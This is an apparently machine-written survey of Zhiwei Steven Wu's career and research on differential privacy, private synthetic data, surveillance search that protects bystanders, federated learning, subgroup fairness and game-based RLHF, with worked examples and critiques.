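# The career and research of Zhiwei Steven Wu

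## Education, posts and honours

Zhiwei Steven Wu is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He studies algorithms that learn from data about people, and much of his work concerns guarantees that these algorithms should meet, such as revealing little about any one person or not treating some groups worse than others. He has also worked on learning from human preferences and on ways to test whether machine learning systems do what their builders claim. He trained at the University of Pennsylvania, spent a year at Microsoft Research in New York and taught at the University of Minnesota before joining Carnegie Mellon.

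Wu's papers appear under both "Zhiwei Steven Wu" and "Steven Wu", and the shorter form is common enough to cause mix-ups within a single school. Another Steven Wu, who works on robotics and path planning, was an undergraduate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon when he wrote his personal page. The surname alone is even more ambiguous. The Okawa Research Grant that Kohlhaas (2026) announced for the university in November 2026, in *Wu Receives Okawa Research Grant To Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, went to Sherry Wu, a different professor there.

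### Career

Wu received his doctorate in computer and information science from Penn in 2017. His supervisors were Michael Kearns, a machine learning theorist, and Aaron Roth, co-author of a standard textbook on differential privacy (defined below). In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Data Privacy Beyond Differential Privacy*, Wu (2017) counted himself among the first students Kearns and Roth advised together. The dissertation applies privacy guarantees to markets and social networks and grew out of four joint papers. Roth co-wrote all four, and Justin Hsu co-wrote three. The acknowledgements also name Seth Neel, with whom Wu, Kearns and Roth later wrote about fairness. The examining committee included Sampath Kannan, Alexander Rakhlin and Rakesh Vohra of Penn, and Tim Roughgarden, then at Stanford.

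The title on the dissertation's title page is the one to search for. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Wu gives the right year and advisers but a different title, *New Frameworks and Algorithms for Differential Privacy*.

As a doctoral student, Wu held internships at Microsoft Research, where he worked on topics outside his dissertation. He thanked six mentors from those internships, including Nicole Immorlica, Alex Slivkins and Vasilis Syrgkanis. He returned as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate. According to Caltech's *Special Seminar in CMS and HSS*, a notice for a talk he gave while at Minnesota, he worked in the Machine Learning and Algorithmic Economics groups of the New York laboratory from 2017 to 2018. Both fields fit his dissertation, about half of which concerns people who might misreport their data if they could benefit from lying.

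He then became an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Minnesota, and moved to Carnegie Mellon around 2020. His main appointment there is in the Software and Societal Systems Department, where he belongs to the Societal Computing program. He is also affiliated with the Machine Learning Department and the Human-Computer Interaction Institute. All three are part of the university's School of Computer Science, now named after Kenneth C. Griffin.

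His current rank is uncertain. A university page from April 2025 lists him as an assistant professor, while an aggregator site lists him as an associate professor in 2026. A promotion in between would be unsurprising at this stage of his career, but the aggregator is weak evidence that it happened.

The record of his students is also incomplete. Jiahao Zhang, a doctoral candidate in the School of Computer Science who works on algorithmic game theory and information design, names Wu as his adviser on his personal website, which is good evidence but not an official listing. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists no students under Wu's name, but this is weak evidence that he has none, because the database depends on people sending in entries.

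### A prize for the dissertation, and grants for later work

Wu has received both prizes for completed work and funding for proposed research. His dissertation won Penn's Morris and Dorothy Rubinoff Award for the best thesis, and he later shared a 2023 prize from a US–UK competition on privacy technology.

Wu's first research funding came from companies and the US government. By the time of the Caltech talk, it included an Amazon Research Award, a Facebook Research Award, a Google Faculty Research Award, a J.P. Morgan faculty award, a Mozilla research grant and support from the National Science Foundation.

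In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $584,108 over two years for a machine unlearning project that Wu leads with Virginia Smith, also a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. The project came in through an open call for technical AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy placed it under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The funder's classification does not establish Wu's own view of those risks.

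### The agenda in Wu's own words

Wu's fullest short account of his aims is the abstract of his Caltech talk. He wrote that algorithms trained on detailed personal data now inform consequential decisions about people, raising concerns that they erode privacy, create new kinds of discrimination and break other social norms. He wanted machine learning to be "better aligned with societal values", chiefly fairness and privacy, and its methods to stay reliable when people react to them. He was using "aligned" to discuss privacy and discrimination, not the control of very capable systems, which readers from AI safety might assume he meant. He chose to present recent work on fairness in machine learning and on differentially private synthetic data.

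Wu's later description of his field, on the social network Bluesky, has a different emphasis. It lists the algorithmic foundations of responsible AI, with privacy and uncertainty quantification as examples, and interactive learning, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example. Uncertainty quantification means reliably measuring how uncertain a prediction is. RLHF means using people's comparisons between outputs to train a model to produce outputs they prefer. The profile doesn't mention fairness or economics, but it is two lines long and gives only examples, so he may not have dropped either. It does show that RLHF had become something he wanted to be known for. The posts he shared from other people in late 2024 and early 2025 also discuss RLHF papers, some of which treat it as a game.

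Wu does not appear to have given an interview or talk, or written a post, about AI risk or governance, but he has taken a position on privacy. In his dissertation he called removing identifying details "simply not a solution" and argued that privacy needs a mathematical definition because improvised protections keep failing.

### Differential privacy

Two of the failures he had in mind explain the form of the definition. Netflix once released its users' film ratings without their names so that researchers could compete to build a better recommendation system. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified users by matching the ratings against public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Netflix was sued and cancelled its later contests.

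The other case is more unsettling, because nobody had published any individual records. Genetic studies of a disease used to publish how common each of a great many genetic variants was among the patients. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that somebody who already had a person's genetic data could use those frequencies to work out whether that person was in the patient group, and so whether they had the disease. One person's presence shifts each frequency only a tiny amount, but the shifts add up across so many variants.

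So neither deleting names nor publishing only totals is safe in general. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006, starts from the influence of a single record. It is a guarantee that the output of an analysis is almost equally likely whether or not the data include any one person's record. Let M be a randomised algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and for every set S of possible outputs,

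Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss, so smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the output ignores the data and is useless. At ε = 0.1 one person's record can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. At ε = 10 it can make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee still formally holds but offers almost no protection. Calling a system differentially private without giving ε therefore doesn't show how strong its privacy guarantee is.

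The simplest example is a survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question. Each person flips a coin in secret. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. A person therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. Bob, for example, says "yes" with probability 3/4 if his true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no, a ratio of 3. The ratio for "no" is also 3. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

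With a factor of 3, an observer who thought there was a 10% chance that Bob's true answer was yes will raise that to 25% after hearing him say yes. That is a real change, but the observer is still far from certain and can learn no more than this, whatever else they know about Bob.

The analyst can still estimate p, the fraction of the population whose true answer is yes. The expected fraction of "yes" replies is q = 1/4 + p/2, so the analyst estimates p as 2q − 1/2. With 1,000 people and 400 "yes" replies, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

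In this version, people don't have to trust anyone. If they are willing to trust a curator who holds the true answers, they can get far more accurate results for the same ε. In the basic example in the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy*, an analyst asks how many people in a database have some property, and the curator replies with the true count plus a little random noise. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise only has to be large enough to hide a difference of 1. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) with scale 1/ε. At ε = ln 3, the answer is typically off by about one person, while the coin-flipping survey of 1,000 people is typically off by twenty or more.

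The definition is convenient to build with because further work on the output cannot weaken the guarantee and privacy losses add up predictably. However long an analyst studies the noisy answers, the privacy loss stays at ε unless the analyst goes back to the data. If Bob answers the same survey question twice, with fresh coins, the ratio for two "yes" replies is 9, and ε doubles to 2 ln 3. An algorithm designer can therefore treat ε as a budget and divide it among the steps of a long computation.

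Many algorithms satisfy only a looser version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Wu's dissertation gives the example of an algorithm that picks a few people at random and publishes their full records. It satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ of about 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. This algorithm clearly isn't private, so δ must be far below 1/n.

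Differential privacy also does not try to prevent harm that a study would have caused someone even without his data. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Bob's insurer, which knows that he smokes, raises his premium. The study has left Bob worse off, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so by this definition it has not violated his privacy. One can disagree that this is what people want from privacy, but the definition has the advantage of leaving science possible, since any study that teaches us something about smokers will teach us something about Bob.

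### Synthetic data and zero-sum games

Synthetic data are artificial records that an algorithm generates to resemble a real dataset, and that the owner releases in its place. This lets researchers run any analysis they like, including ones the owner never thought of. A generator that copies its inputs too closely will leak them, so synthetic data are not automatically private. The 2025 MIDST competition invited entrants to exploit such leaks. If the generator is differentially private, that guarantee also covers every later analysis of its output.

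In a zero-sum game between two players, whatever one gains the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a penny if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable habit, so each player does best to choose at random with equal odds. Wu uses such games to design algorithms. One player proposes a solution, such as a synthetic dataset, and the other looks for the question on which that solution does worst. When neither can gain by changing strategy, the first player has made its worst error as small as it can.

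## Differential privacy, from the dissertation to federated learning

The standard definition of differential privacy suits a trusted curator who holds a fixed database, publishes results from it, and gives everyone in it the same protection. Most of Wu's dissertation is about problems where at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. People may get something in return for their data, so the result has to depend on what each of them reported. Or an investigator may be trying to find some of the people in the data. The first part of the dissertation keeps the standard definition and addresses the more practical problem that the best algorithms took far too long to run on data with many columns.

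### Many questions about wide data

A counting query computes the fraction of records with some property, such as the fraction of patients who are over 50, smoke and exercise. If a database has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 166 million ways to pick three of them. A curator who adds separate noise to each answer has to add more noise as the number of queries grows, so researchers turned to synthetic data, which can be used to answer all the queries at once. One such algorithm, MWEM, is accurate, but it stores a weight for every possible record. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, that is about a billion weights, and with 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

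Gaboardi, Gallego Arias and colleagues (2014), in *Dual Query*, got around this by swapping the roles in a zero-sum game. The first player picks a record x and the second picks a query q. The first player's loss is q(D) − q(x), where q(D) is the true answer on the real dataset D, and q(x) is 1 if x has the property that q counts and 0 otherwise. The list of queries includes the opposite of each one, so the second player can exploit answers that are too high as well as ones that are too low. If the first player drew records at random from D, the average loss would be zero for every query. The loss at equilibrium is therefore zero, and the synthetic dataset is a mixture of records close enough to equilibrium to answer every query nearly correctly.

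MWEM keeps its weights on the records. Dual Query keeps them on the queries, of which there may be only a few hundred thousand. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm samples some queries at random according to their weights, which start out equal.
2. An optimisation solver looks for the single record that satisfies as many of the sampled queries as possible.
3. That record joins the synthetic dataset.
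4. The algorithm shifts weight towards the queries that the new record answers badly.

The second step is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. The researchers used CPLEX, a standard commercial solver with no privacy protection. This is safe because the solver receives only the sampled queries, not the real data. The true answers to those queries can be left out because they are the same whichever record the solver picks.

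The real data influence only the weights, and so the choice of which queries to sample. One person's record changes each true answer by at most 1/n, where n is the number of people. After t − 1 rounds it can therefore have changed a query's running score by at most (t − 1)/n, and each sample in round t costs at most 2η(t − 1)/n of privacy, where η (eta) is the size of the weight updates. Adding up s samples in each of T rounds gives

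ε = ηT(T − 1)s/n.

In one experiment, n was 30,162, η was 0.4, and the algorithm sampled 35 queries in each of 47 rounds, which gives an ε of about 1. The formula for ε doesn't depend on the solver's performance, so if CPLEX hits its time limit (20 seconds per call in the experiments) and returns a mediocre record, the synthetic data become less accurate but no less private.

The experiments ran on a mid-range desktop computer and used three real datasets: census data with 30,162 records and 235 yes-or-no attributes, network traffic with 494,021 records and 396 attributes, and the Netflix ratings, with 480,189 users and 17,770 films. On the network data, with ε = 1, the average error was below 0.01, so a true answer of 20% would typically come out between 19% and 21%. A fake dataset of all zeros had an average error of 0.11.

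Dual Query can run on artificial data with up to 512,000 attributes, but its results there are less impressive because it doesn't learn very much. Its average error was 8%, while a dataset containing every possible record once, which uses no information from the data, would have an error of about 11%.

Gaboardi and colleagues acknowledged other limits. MWEM was more accurate on a version of the census data with only 17 attributes. The synthetic data may not resemble the real data in respects that the chosen queries don't measure. The researchers also tuned the algorithm's settings separately for each dataset without counting the resulting privacy loss. In the main tests they set δ at 0.001, which is far above 1/n for all three datasets and so too large by the usual standard. The same runs also satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million if ε is about 1.4 times as large. That δ is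 well below 1/n for the census data but only barely below it for Netflix.

### When people get something back

Suppose a health service has limited places on several treatment programmes and asks people how much they value each programme. A good allocation gives Ann a place on the programme she wants. But her preference may reveal her medical condition, so she has good reason to keep it private.

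Standard differential privacy makes this impossible. It treats the full list of who got what as the output, including Ann's own assignment. If ε = 0.1 and she has a 90% chance of getting the addiction programme when she asks for it, she must also have at least an 81% chance of getting it when she asks for something else.

But Ann already knows what she asked for, so there is no harm in letting her own place depend on it. Joint differential privacy, which Kearns, Mallesh Pai, Roth and Jonathan Ullman had introduced, protects her report only from everybody else. Write M(D)₋ᵢ for the outputs that go to everyone except person i. The algorithm M is jointly differentially private if, for every person i, every two sets of reports D and D′ that differ only in i's report, and every set S of possible outputs,

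Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

So even if all the other participants compare what they received, they learn almost nothing about Ann's report. The guarantee assumes that her own allocation stays private, so it doesn't protect her if the neighbours see her walking into the addiction clinic.

To build algorithms that meet this definition, Wu and his co-authors used what the dissertation calls the billboard model. The algorithm posts a public signal that satisfies ordinary differential privacy, and each person works out their own share from that signal and their own private information. For allocating goods, the signal is a list of prices. Prices rise with demand, which the algorithm counts with added noise. Each person then takes the best deal for them at the posted prices. Because only the prices need protecting, the designer can reuse existing differential privacy tools.

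It works best when there are many copies of each good. If a programme has only one place and Bob doesn't get it, he can infer that somebody else valued it more. No choice of noise can hide this while still giving the place to the person who values it most.

The same construction limits what anyone can gain by lying. Given the posted prices, Ann does best by telling the truth, because the algorithm then picks the best item for her. Her only reason to lie would be to move the prices, and differential privacy ensures that she can hardly move them. If she values every outcome between 0 and 1, lying can raise her expected benefit by a factor of at most e^ε, which is a gain of at most about 0.105 when ε = 0.1. This bound assumes δ = 0 and ignores the chance that her item runs out. Joint differential privacy alone would not be enough to discourage lying, because it doesn't limit how Ann's allocation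 depends on her own report. It would allow a rule that gave her a better item whenever she lied.

The dissertation extends this approach from allocating goods to a wider family of optimisation problems. Privacy and honest reporting usually require separate methods in economics, but here the noise helps with both.

### Protecting bystanders but not suspects

The last line of work does not protect everyone equally. Kearns had served on a National Research Council committee that concluded that no technology could fully replace the bulk collection of communications data for national security. According to Penn Today, this led him, Roth, Wu and Grigory Yaroslavtsev to look for a compromise in which an agency that already has the data could search it for suspects while guaranteeing some privacy to everyone else.

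The article's example is Betty, who has a rare disease. She is in contact with Alice, a specialist in the disease who lives in the same small town, and with Charles, a relative who is also a doctor. Investigators looking into insurance fraud at Charles's practice follow his contacts through Betty to Alice's practice, and find fraud there too. If they arrest both doctors, people who know the family may work out what connected them and so learn of Betty's illness, even though she has done nothing wrong and nobody published her data.

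In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (January 2016), Kearns, Roth and colleagues treat a person's list of contacts as the private data. They split the population into a targeted group and a protected group. A search algorithm satisfies ε-protected differential privacy if the usual inequality holds for every pair of networks that have the same split and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. This definition does not limit what the search can reveal about contacts between two targets or about who is a target.

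The search starts from one known target and has a limited number of investigations, each of which establishes whether one person is a target. It investigates the known target's contacts, then the contacts of each new target it finds, until it has found every target in that connected group, or cell. This stage needs no noise because it identifies exactly the members of the cell, whatever contacts the bystanders have.

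The algorithm adds noise when the search has to jump to a new cell, because the jump might go through somebody like Betty. It scores everyone not yet investigated by how close they are to the known targets (by shared contacts, for example), adds random noise to each score, and investigates people in the resulting order until it finds a target. Each jump adds ε to the privacy loss, so the total for finding k cells is (k − 1)ε, however many people the search investigates along the way.

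The researchers tested the private search on 235,710 film actors linked by shared films and 956,043 computer science authors linked by co-authorship. They generated artificial targets with a random process that spread through the network. Each jump added 1/20 to the privacy loss, so a search could make 13 jumps before one bystander's contacts could make any outcome twice as likely. When one cell was much larger than the rest, the private search found almost as many targets as the ordinary one, and the factor by which a bystander's contacts could change an outcome's likelihood levelled off at about 1.17. With several medium-sized cells, the private search fell further behind, and when all the cells were small, both searches did badly. Since the researchers controlled the size of the cells, these results don't show how the search would do against a real conspiracy.

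A privacy-preserving search may well investigate more innocent people than an ordinary search, because the noise sends investigators to less likely suspects. The 2015 preprint by Kearns, Roth and colleagues, *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, gives the extreme case of investigating the entire population, which achieves ε = 0 because it makes no use of anyone's contacts. The published version says that investigations themselves cause a kind of privacy loss that the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls intrusion, and that the algorithm trades one kind of privacy against the other. It also assumes that nobody notices the investigations. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote "That's a lot of intrusion" in comments for Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*.

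A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide who counts as a target. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on his blog, in *Research on Balancing Privacy with Surveillance* (2016), one reader asked whether the police in China, Saudi Arabia or Ferguson would decide, or the FBI. The mathematics doesn't settle this, because the split between targets and everyone else is an input to the algorithms. A government that treated protesters as targets would remove their protection without changing ε.

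The authors answered mostly by limiting their claims. They called the work a proof of concept, assumed that an investigation never gets a person's status wrong, and left open what to do when being a target depends on the private data. Kearns told Pacific Standard that giving his own opinion of bulk collection "would detract" from the scientific aim. That seems a fair defence of a theorem, but it is less help to anyone deciding whether an agency should use the algorithm. Techdirt's *Algorithm Might Protect Non-Targets Caught In Surveillance* (2016) doubted that agencies would want to use it, since they face few consequences for harming bystanders.

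### Federated learning and the puffle entry

All of these methods let a central party see the raw data, which hospitals and health agencies often can't agree to. Federated learning trains a model across several data holders without pooling their raw data. A central server sends out a model, each holder trains it on its own records and returns the updated version, and the server averages the updates and repeats the process.

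The updates can still leak information about individuals, so the holders also need differential privacy. When the holders are phones, it makes sense to hide each phone's influence, because each phone is roughly one person. But a hospital has thousands of patients, who each need protection. In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022), each data holder, or silo, therefore sets its own privacy target for its records and adds enough noise during training to meet it.

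This creates a reason to cooperate. The silos add their noise independently, so it partly cancels when the server averages their models. With ten equally noisy silos, the average has a bit less than a third of the noise of any one model. But a single averaged model may suit none of the silos, because a rural hospital and a city hospital see different patients.

The proposed compromise is to give each silo k its own model wₖ, trained to minimise

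(error on its own data) + (λ/2) · ‖wₖ − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of all the silos' models. The second term pulls each model towards the average, and λ (lambda) sets how hard it pulls. At λ = 0 every silo trains alone, and at a very large λ they all end up with nearly the same model. The pull adds no privacy cost of its own, because the models that go into the average are already noisy. Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, report that a value in between beat both extremes, and that the best λ was larger when privacy was stricter, since silos with noisier models have more to gain from sharing.

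Ken Ziyu Liu, Shengyuan Hu, Tian Li, Wu and Virginia Smith entered this method in the US–UK prize challenge under the team name "puffle". They won first place and $100,000 in the pandemic track, according to *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*, the results page from NIST, the US standards agency that co-sponsored the challenge. The task used a simulated outbreak in Virginia, with about 7.7 million people and 186 million contacts split by region. Entrants received data from 56 days of the outbreak and had to predict who would be infected in the next seven. Only about 0.3% of people were, which makes infections hard to predict even without privacy protections.

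Puffle's model was a simple linear classifier. It used each person's age, activities and infection history, along with the same facts about a sample of their contacts. Including contacts complicates the privacy accounting because one person's data also appear in the descriptions of the people they met.

In its summary on the NIST page, the team says the framework offers "strong, provable privacy protection". The framework can offer this, but the version the team entered did not. Liu and Smith write that the team chose an ε above 500 for the competition. At ε = 500, the factor e^ε has 218 digits, so the mathematical guarantee is worthless. Liu and Smith defend the noise as a practical obstacle to attackers, and say that how much it protects people depends on the data, the model and the actual threats. That may be right, but it is a reason to test the system, whereas differential privacy was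 supposed to guarantee protection mathematically.

Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* reports that four teams submitted complete entries to the pandemic track. Three went on to face "red teams", which had two and a half weeks and full access to the code to attack the entries. The winning red team, from ETH Zurich, mainly examined whether the pandemic entries were useful enough to justify their privacy risks. It reported that the entries had little utility and did no better than models that each silo trained alone with more privacy.

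This result is awkward for puffle, because training alone is the same method with λ set to zero. If that does as well with more privacy, there was no point in cooperating. The red team's published summary gives no figures and doesn't single out puffle, so it is hard to tell how serious the criticism is for this entry. The judges had the red teams' results and still put puffle first in the final ranking, but they were ranking three entries, and accuracy was one of six criteria, which also included efficiency and ease of use.

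The choice of ε may explain part of the disappointment. In the earlier research, sharing helped mainly by averaging away the noise, and at an ε above 500 there is little noise to average. The silos in the competition were also large, so each had plenty of its own data to learn from. With a stricter ε and smaller silos, the method might have looked better against local training, though everyone's predictions would probably have been worse.

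Liu and Smith raise another problem, which applies even when the noise is substantial. Choosing λ by trying different values on private data also uses up privacy. They found that the privacy loss from trying about ten values, once counted, could outweigh the whole advantage of the best one, which they called "surprising but somewhat depressing". The Dual Query experiments had left out this privacy loss eight years earlier.

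## Fairness across subgroups and learning from human preferences

Dual Query framed a privacy problem as a zero-sum game, and Wu has used the same approach in two other areas. In his work on fairness, one player builds a classifier and the other looks for the group that the classifier treats worst. In his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model plays against copies of itself to produce the outputs people prefer.

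### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants and accepts all the black men, all the white women and nobody else.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| White | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Total | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

A lender can approve 50% of applicants of each race and each gender while approving no black women and no white men, and a regulator who checks race and gender separately will miss this. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise without anyone intending it. Penn Engineering's *Combatting Fairness Gerrymandering with Socially Conscious Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that equalises its errors by race, by gender and by income by concentrating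 them on poor black women, a group it was not programmed to check.

Wu wrote the paper with Kearns, Roth and Seth Neel, then a doctoral student at Penn. They proposed subgroup fairness, which applies the test to a very large collection of overlapping groups. The violation for a group g is

(g's share of the population) × |g's acceptance rate − the overall acceptance rate|.

For black women this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and for women as a whole it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. A classifier passes if no group in the collection has a violation above a chosen limit γ (gamma). The same definition works for other rates, such as how often a classifier wrongly flags people. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed a similar idea for predicted probabilities.

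The large number of groups is a problem, since thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion combinations. The data needed to measure them all grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computing time.

Finding the worst-treated group without checking each one is hard because it amounts to finding the rule that best predicts the lender's decisions from race and gender alone. For example, the rule "reject black women and accept everyone else" gets 75 of the 100 decisions right. When the overall acceptance rate is 50%, the accuracy of a rule that rejects one group and accepts everyone else is always 50% plus twice the group's violation, which here is 50% + 2 × 12.5%. The most accurate rule of this kind is therefore the one that rejects the worst-treated group.

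This is a standard problem called agnostic learning, in which the learner looks for the best rule of a given kind without assuming that any rule fits perfectly. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve it in every case, even for simple kinds of rule, so none can always audit for subgroup fairness either. But ordinary methods such as linear regression often find good rules in real data, and Kearns and colleagues could use them as auditors. An auditor needs only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the true outcomes, so it could check a lender without the other data the lender had bought.

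To train a fair classifier, a learner and an auditor take turns:

1. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties, where the penalties are for unfairness to groups the auditor has already found.
2. The auditor looks for the group with the largest violation, averaged over all the learner's classifiers so far. If the violation is above γ, the learner has to take that group into account from then on.

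The result is a mixture of classifiers, and a random draw determines which one handles each case. Two identical applicants can therefore get different decisions, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

One version of this algorithm provably gets close to the most accurate fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds. The proof assumes that both players can solve their learning problems perfectly, which the hardness result shows is not always possible. The experiments used a simpler version with a weaker guarantee, and both players used linear regression.

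### What the fairness experiments found

The first experiment used records of 1,994 US communities to predict which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor looked for groups of communities where the classifier labelled low-crime places as high-crime too often or too rarely. It could define groups by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly about race.

Predicting low crime everywhere gives an error of 30%. The algorithm found a range of compromises, from an error of about 12% with a fairness violation of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no violation that the auditor could detect. Removing all detectable unfairness therefore roughly halved the improvement over predicting low crime everywhere.

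Removing most of the violation raised the error less. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, cut the violation on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 12% to 16%. A violation of 0.026 could be a 26-point gap for a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data.

They also tested whether their more complex method was needed by comparing it on four datasets with a method that equalises error rates for one attribute at a time. The simpler method left much larger subgroup violations on three datasets but did almost as well on the fourth, which covered law students. This is good evidence that the problem arises in practice, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls such violations pervasive across common fairness methods. The 2018 experiments alone can't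 support that claim, because they included only one such method for comparison.

The algorithm also had not converged on census income data after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers measured fairness and accuracy on the training data, so the results don't show how well either would carry over to new cases. And an auditor based on linear regression can miss unfair groups. To check for this, the researchers limited the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and examined 400 groups directly. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 over about 1,300 rounds. This is reassuring for two attributes, but the same check isn't feasible for 18 attributes.

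### Which groups should count?

The size of the violation depends on which groups the auditor may consider. In the lending example, the same decisions produce a violation of 0 if only single attributes count, 0.125 if combinations such as "black women" count, and 0.25 if the auditor may also treat black women and white men together as one group.

Kong (2022) presents this as a dilemma in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* If every combination of attributes counts, the groups keep splitting until each contains one person. If the splitting stops earlier, unfairness can still go undetected inside the smallest groups allowed. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) also object to the lack of a stopping point in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. (The first author is Shaolong Wu of Harvard, not Zhiwei Steven Wu.) They add that thousands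 of constraints might leave no solution. This is wrong for subgroup fairness, since a classifier that accepts everybody always passes, but it is reasonable to worry that the remaining solutions will be inaccurate.

Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu had anticipated part of this, noting that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible group, because a critic could always define a group after the fact as the people it misclassified. So they argued that groups must be defined in advance by reasonably simple rules about protected attributes. If the rules are simple enough and the dataset is large enough, a fairness violation in the data will reflect one in the population. Kearns repeated the point in slides for the Philadelphia Fed, giving individuals as an example of groups that are too fine to protect in general.

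It is a good argument for having a limit, but somebody has to decide where to set that limit on grounds outside the mathematics, as with the choice of targets in the surveillance work.

Multiplying by a group's size can also hide unfair treatment of a small group. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) considers a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the two groups are equally large, the minority's violation is 0.175. If the minority is 1% of the population, the violation is only about 0.007, so a limit of 0.01 would allow the classifier, although each member of the minority is just as badly off.

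The authors use the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate an acceptance rate from a handful of people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that estimates for small groups can become meaningless, but argues that it is morally inadequate to "lower the fairness bar" to get around this. The statistical defence is also weaker for large datasets. In a dataset of a million people, a group making up 1% has 10,000 members, enough to detect a 70-point gap. A regulator could choose a much smaller γ, but that would tighten the requirement for every other group too.

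### When preferences go in circles

Alekh Agarwal, whose earlier fairness algorithm inspired the contest between learner and auditor, also worked with Wu on RLHF. The standard method starts by fitting a reward model, which gives every output x a score r(x). Researchers usually assume that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals 1/2 when the scores are equal.

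Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers from best to worst. The first group's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No score r can represent these majority preferences, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A).

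The best a reward model can do here is to give all three answers the same score. But if A scores slightly higher by chance, reinforcement learning can train the language model to answer A almost every time, even though two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the score and treat the problem as a game. Gokul Swamy and Wu were at Carnegie Mellon, and Agarwal and the other two authors were at Google. In their game, each player chooses a probability distribution over outputs and tries to produce the output that people prefer. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a person prefers x to y, minus the probability that they prefer y to x. The minimax winner is the distribution p that achieves

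max over p of min over q of E[P(x, y)], with x drawn from p and y from q.

In other words, no rival distribution can beat it more than half the time. In the example, it gives each answer with probability 1/3. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins 1/3 of comparisons when it answers B and wins 2/3 when it answers C, for an average of 1/2. People in each group still get their least favourite answer a third of the time, but a model that always answered A would give the second group their least favourite every time.

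The idea comes from voting theory. A minimax winner always exists, and if one output beats all the others, the minimax winner chooses that output.

Solving a game normally means training two models against each other, which is often unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that one model is enough because the game is symmetric, so two players that start out the same and update in the same way remain the same. In practice, the model produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The model takes a reinforcement learning step with these rewards, then repeats the process. The researchers call this self-play preference optimisation, or SPO.

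If the model answers A too often, C will win most of its comparisons, and training will shift the model towards C. The model may then keep cycling through the answers, so the main guarantee applies to the average of the models produced during training, not to the final model. In one test, a simulated ant-like robot with circular preferences about where to stop traced circles as training went on.

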